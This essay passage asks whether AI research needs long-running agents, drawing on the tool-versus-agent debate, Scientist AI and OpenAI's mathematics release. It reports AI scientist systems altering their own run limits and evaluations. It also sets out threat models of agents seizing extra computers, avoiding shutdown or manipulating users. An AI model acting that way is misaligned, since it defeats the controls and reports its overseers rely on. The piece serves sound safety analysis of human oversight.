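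Human choices would eventually limit the speed-up, because in this example even instant execution could make the work only five times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that METR had not yet seen such a bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues also allow that progress in AI may depend less on open-ended research than on steadily improving well-defined scores. In that case, agents could greatly speed up the field while remaining poor at choosing its direction.

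## Does useful research require an AI that pursues long-term goals?

Some useful research does not require an AI that pursues long-term goals. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model. In nearly every case, the model had worked from a single prompt on a problem people gave it. It is less clear whether a research programme lasting years could consist of short, separate jobs like these. This matters for safety because an AI that pursues a goal for a long time has more opportunity to pursue it in ways nobody wanted.

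Researchers were arguing about this well before language models could do research. In that debate, "agent" means a system that acts on the world to achieve a goal, not just a language model in a loop.

### Tools that inform and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but leaves the driving to him.

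*Tools versus agents*, a post about the critique, quotes his definitions. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including likely intermediate outcomes and other good options, while the agent carries out the action. Suppose someone asks each of them to prevent human suffering, and the calculation produces two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. The tool would show both plans to the person, who would pick the second, but the agent might carry out the first.

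Karnofsky believed that a tool could have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad ability at or above human level. The post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes his view that this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that such a tool would be hard to build and was not obviously what developers would or should build. The difficulty lies in summarizing a plan for the person who approves it. A driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan to cure a disease may have thousands of consequences, and the tool has to decide which ones the person would want to know about. If it leaves out the one that would have changed the person's mind, the person will approve a harmful plan. Choosing what to mention requires much the same knowledge of human values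 as giving an agent a safe goal.

Google's Co-Scientist comes close to Karnofsky's definition of a tool. It also shows the problem with summaries, because the oncologists who used it to look for leukaemia drugs relied on its judgment about every drug below its top 30.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would turn tools into agents even if safe tools were possible, because agents would be more useful. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. It can also choose which data to collect, so it may learn faster than a tool limited to the data people provide. The second advantage matters most in research, where choosing the next experiment is a large part of the work.

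### Two designs that avoid a long-term agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned the assumption that highly capable AI would be a single agent with its own aims. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. In a laboratory, one service might search the literature, another propose hypotheses and a third check the statistics. Together they could cover all of research, including the development of new services, without any of them having a goal beyond its current job. Drexler didn't dismiss the dangers of agents, and a comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

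*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI. Unlike most AI scientist systems, it would not take actions. One part, a world model, would generate theories to explain data, and the other would answer questions by estimating probabilities across those theories. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, not to achieve an outcome or please anyone.

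Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without agency, because probabilities are enough to compare experiments. Return to the invented example of sleep spindles and memory. One theory says that spindles improve memory, and another says that good health increases both. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being right, and there are two possible experiments:

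| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if spindles improve memory | Chance of a positive result if health explains both | Probability that spindles improve memory after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase spindles by playing sounds during sleep, then test recall | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Look for the same correlation in another dataset | 90% | 80% | 53% |

Because the theories start out equally likely, the last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two. The sound experiment is much more informative, and the system can work this out without having any stake in the result. A person then decides whether to run the experiment.

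Someone still has to decide whether these two theories are worth telling apart. Looking only one experiment ahead can also undervalue work such as building a better electrode cap, which would not settle the question by itself but might make ten later experiments possible. The system could instead compare whole programmes of experiments, which would require it to plan far ahead but still not to act.

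A system that only answers questions could also cause harm. Gwern's essay mentions that it might use its answers to manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make questions easier to answer. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system could not then choose an election forecast for its effect on voters. The researchers also propose keeping the training objective independent of what happens in the real world. Their research plan does not show how well these safeguards would work in a very capable system.

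### The argument that research needs agency

The case against these designs can be set out in four premises:

1. Valuable research requires choosing questions.
2. Choosing questions well requires learning from results over long periods.
3. A system that does this must pursue goals over long periods.
4. Pursuing goals over long periods brings a risk of unwanted means.

If all four are true, an AI that does valuable research carries that risk. But the argument is ambiguous about who does the choosing and the learning. A research programme may need both, though people, rather than the AI, can do them.

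### Four thousand questions from people

OpenAI's mathematics release is the clearest case of an AI producing valuable results without choosing the questions. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The release contains 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that each result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

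*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The list includes 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

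The most striking result is weaker evidence of what short jobs can do. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. But OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The other exception to the standard procedure was a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry.

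These results show that the system that answers a question doesn't have to be the one that chose it. Valuable research may still require someone to choose the questions, and here mathematicians had already done much of that by stating the problems and working out which ones mattered, in some cases over decades. One could still argue for agency on the narrower ground that people may run out of good questions or choose worse ones than an AI could. The 722 manuscripts provide little evidence about that, since the model received a list of problems.

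Outsiders also can't tell how much help most of the prompts contained, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies in September to publish the prompts behind such results. If a prompt suggested a method as well as stating the problem, people guided more of the work.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

The model completely solved about 234 problems, about 6% of those it received. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If every attempt cost that much, the project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per complete solution. A success rate this low is affordable only if someone can tell the successes from the failures at low cost.

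Mathematics makes this easier than most fields do because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how the model found it or how many attempts failed. However, someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

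According to the same post, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

Proofs without complete Lean code need expert readers. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of an earlier test on ten research problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The October release contained some errors in such proofs. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. All three lacked Lean code.

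Few other sciences have anything like Lean to check results automatically. A biologist who received 4,000 proposed drug mechanisms could not have a computer discard the wrong 94% overnight, because laboratory tests are slow and often ambiguous. An experiment may also show that the original question rested on a false assumption, whereas a proof answers the problem as stated. A biology programme therefore has to revise its questions as it goes, and a list of 4,000 written at the start would soon be out of date.

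Besides solving problems that others have stated, mathematicians propose definitions, make conjectures and decide which theories to develop. A computer can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but not whether the definition is worth having.

### Does the AI need to learn from results itself?

The second premise, that choosing well requires learning from results over long periods, seems right for fields like biology. But that learning could be stored outside the AI. People could record every experiment and give the records to a new system each morning, much as a scientist taking over a laboratory reads the old notebooks. The four-legged robot project did something like this with its database of one researcher's taste, which changed what the agents explored.

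The main reply is that written records leave out much of what experienced researchers know, such as why an approach seemed unpromising or which results they never quite trusted. A record can also mislead, as it did when the agent in the ten-week image-classification project kept using an outdated setting. But that agent had a continuous record of its own work, so its failure suggests that long-running systems need better judgment about old results, not that they gain this judgment by running continuously.

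So the premise supports long-term learning somewhere in the research programme. It gives less support to the claim that one AI has to do all the learning, at least while people can understand and correct the records.

### Planning for years without pursuing anything for years

The third premise is that a system that learns and chooses in this way must pursue goals over long periods. But a system can recommend a long plan without carrying it out. A service could read the results so far, recommend the next experiment and stop. If someone asked it again a month later, it could give a new answer based on the new results, without having tried to make its first plan succeed.

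Human institutions already work partly like this. A grant review panel may meet for two days and change most of its members from year to year, while the agency it advises supports the same programme for a decade. The panel helps steer the programme, but the agency holds the long-term goal. People using an AI service could hold the long-term goal in the same way.

Gwern would reply that people won't keep doing so, because it is slow. The agent that improved a program for detecting insults ran 74 cycles of experiments in 23 hours. If a person had spent 15 minutes reviewing each cycle, the reviews would have taken 18.5 hours. A laboratory in a hurry could review every tenth cycle, then every fiftieth, and eventually only the final result.

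This prediction has only partial support so far. Developers have removed people from execution wherever they could, but Sakana brought people back to steer The Agentic Scientist because autonomous runs tended to stop at small improvements. Letting systems choose research directions without people has not yet brought a clear advantage. If later systems choose better, it could, and the pressure Gwern describes would then grow.

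Research therefore doesn't require the AI to hold the long-term goal, but its users may find it increasingly convenient to let it do so.

### When a chain of short jobs becomes an agent

Dividing research into short jobs doesn't guarantee that the whole project stays bounded. Suppose a service takes one hour to analyse data and recommend the next step. A programmer writes a short script that turns each recommendation into the next request and saves the results in a file. After six weeks, the service has completed about 1,000 one-hour jobs that together follow a line of research with nobody directing it.

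What matters is how the jobs are connected, and three features separate a set of bounded jobs from a long-running agent:

| Feature | Separate bounded jobs | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | People choose what each job receives from earlier ones | The system's own notes carry over and shape later work |
| Freedom to change the goal | People set the goal of each job | The system can revise or replace its goal |
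| Control over resources | People set a budget, and the job ends when it runs out | The system can obtain or reassign computing, money or laboratory time |

No single feature is enough to make a system pursue long-term goals. A database has persistent memory but does not act on what it stores. Fujimura's agent chose its own question, but its project ended within hours and the next run started afresh. A program that rents more servers when a website is busy controls resources, but for a purpose someone else set.

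A system can keep pursuing something after the people who started it have stopped paying attention if it combines memory, the ability to change its objective, and freedom from a fixed computing budget. Kosmos has the memory but can't change its objective, while FARS could add topics but had to stay within a computing budget.

Human approval helps only if the person giving it could realistically refuse. In the six-week example, requiring someone to press a button every hour would make each job formally separate. But if that person pressed it without reading the recommendation, the system would still be directing the research.

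### How a longer horizon changes the risk

One objection to the last premise is that AI systems use unwanted methods because their goals are badly specified and the checks on them are weak, which can cause trouble in short runs too. The first AI Scientist, for example, sometimes altered its own run limits, and keeping every job short would not have prevented that. A well-designed long project might be safer than a careless short one.

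Bengio and colleagues describe two ways goals can go wrong. In goal misspecification, people state the goal in a way that allows an unintended interpretation. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour later. Either problem could affect a short job too.

However, a longer horizon gives an agent more reason to use some unwanted methods. Suppose an agent could spend ten hours gaining access to a second computer, which would double its speed. The attempt would be pointless in an eight-hour job, but in a 1,000-hour job it would leave 990 hours at double speed, equivalent to 1,980 hours of work. The agent would get more done by making the attempt in any job longer than 20 hours, whatever the research topic. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help an agent achieve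 almost any goal, so a harmless-sounding research objective offers little protection.

This explains why the incentive exists, but not how often an AI system would act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown and argue for precaution because the harm could be irreversible. The documented incidents are much smaller. AI scientist systems have sometimes crossed boundaries to get better results, for example by extending time limits or altering evaluations, but these incidents were not long campaigns to gain resources.

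The example also suggests that limiting an agent's ability to acquire resources would do the most good. If the agent knew it could not obtain a second computer, it would have no reason to spend ten hours trying, even in a longer run. A laboratory could therefore let a system draw on years of results while people kept control of the budget and the goal. The laboratory would lose some speed, and someone would have to read the system's recommendations before approving them.
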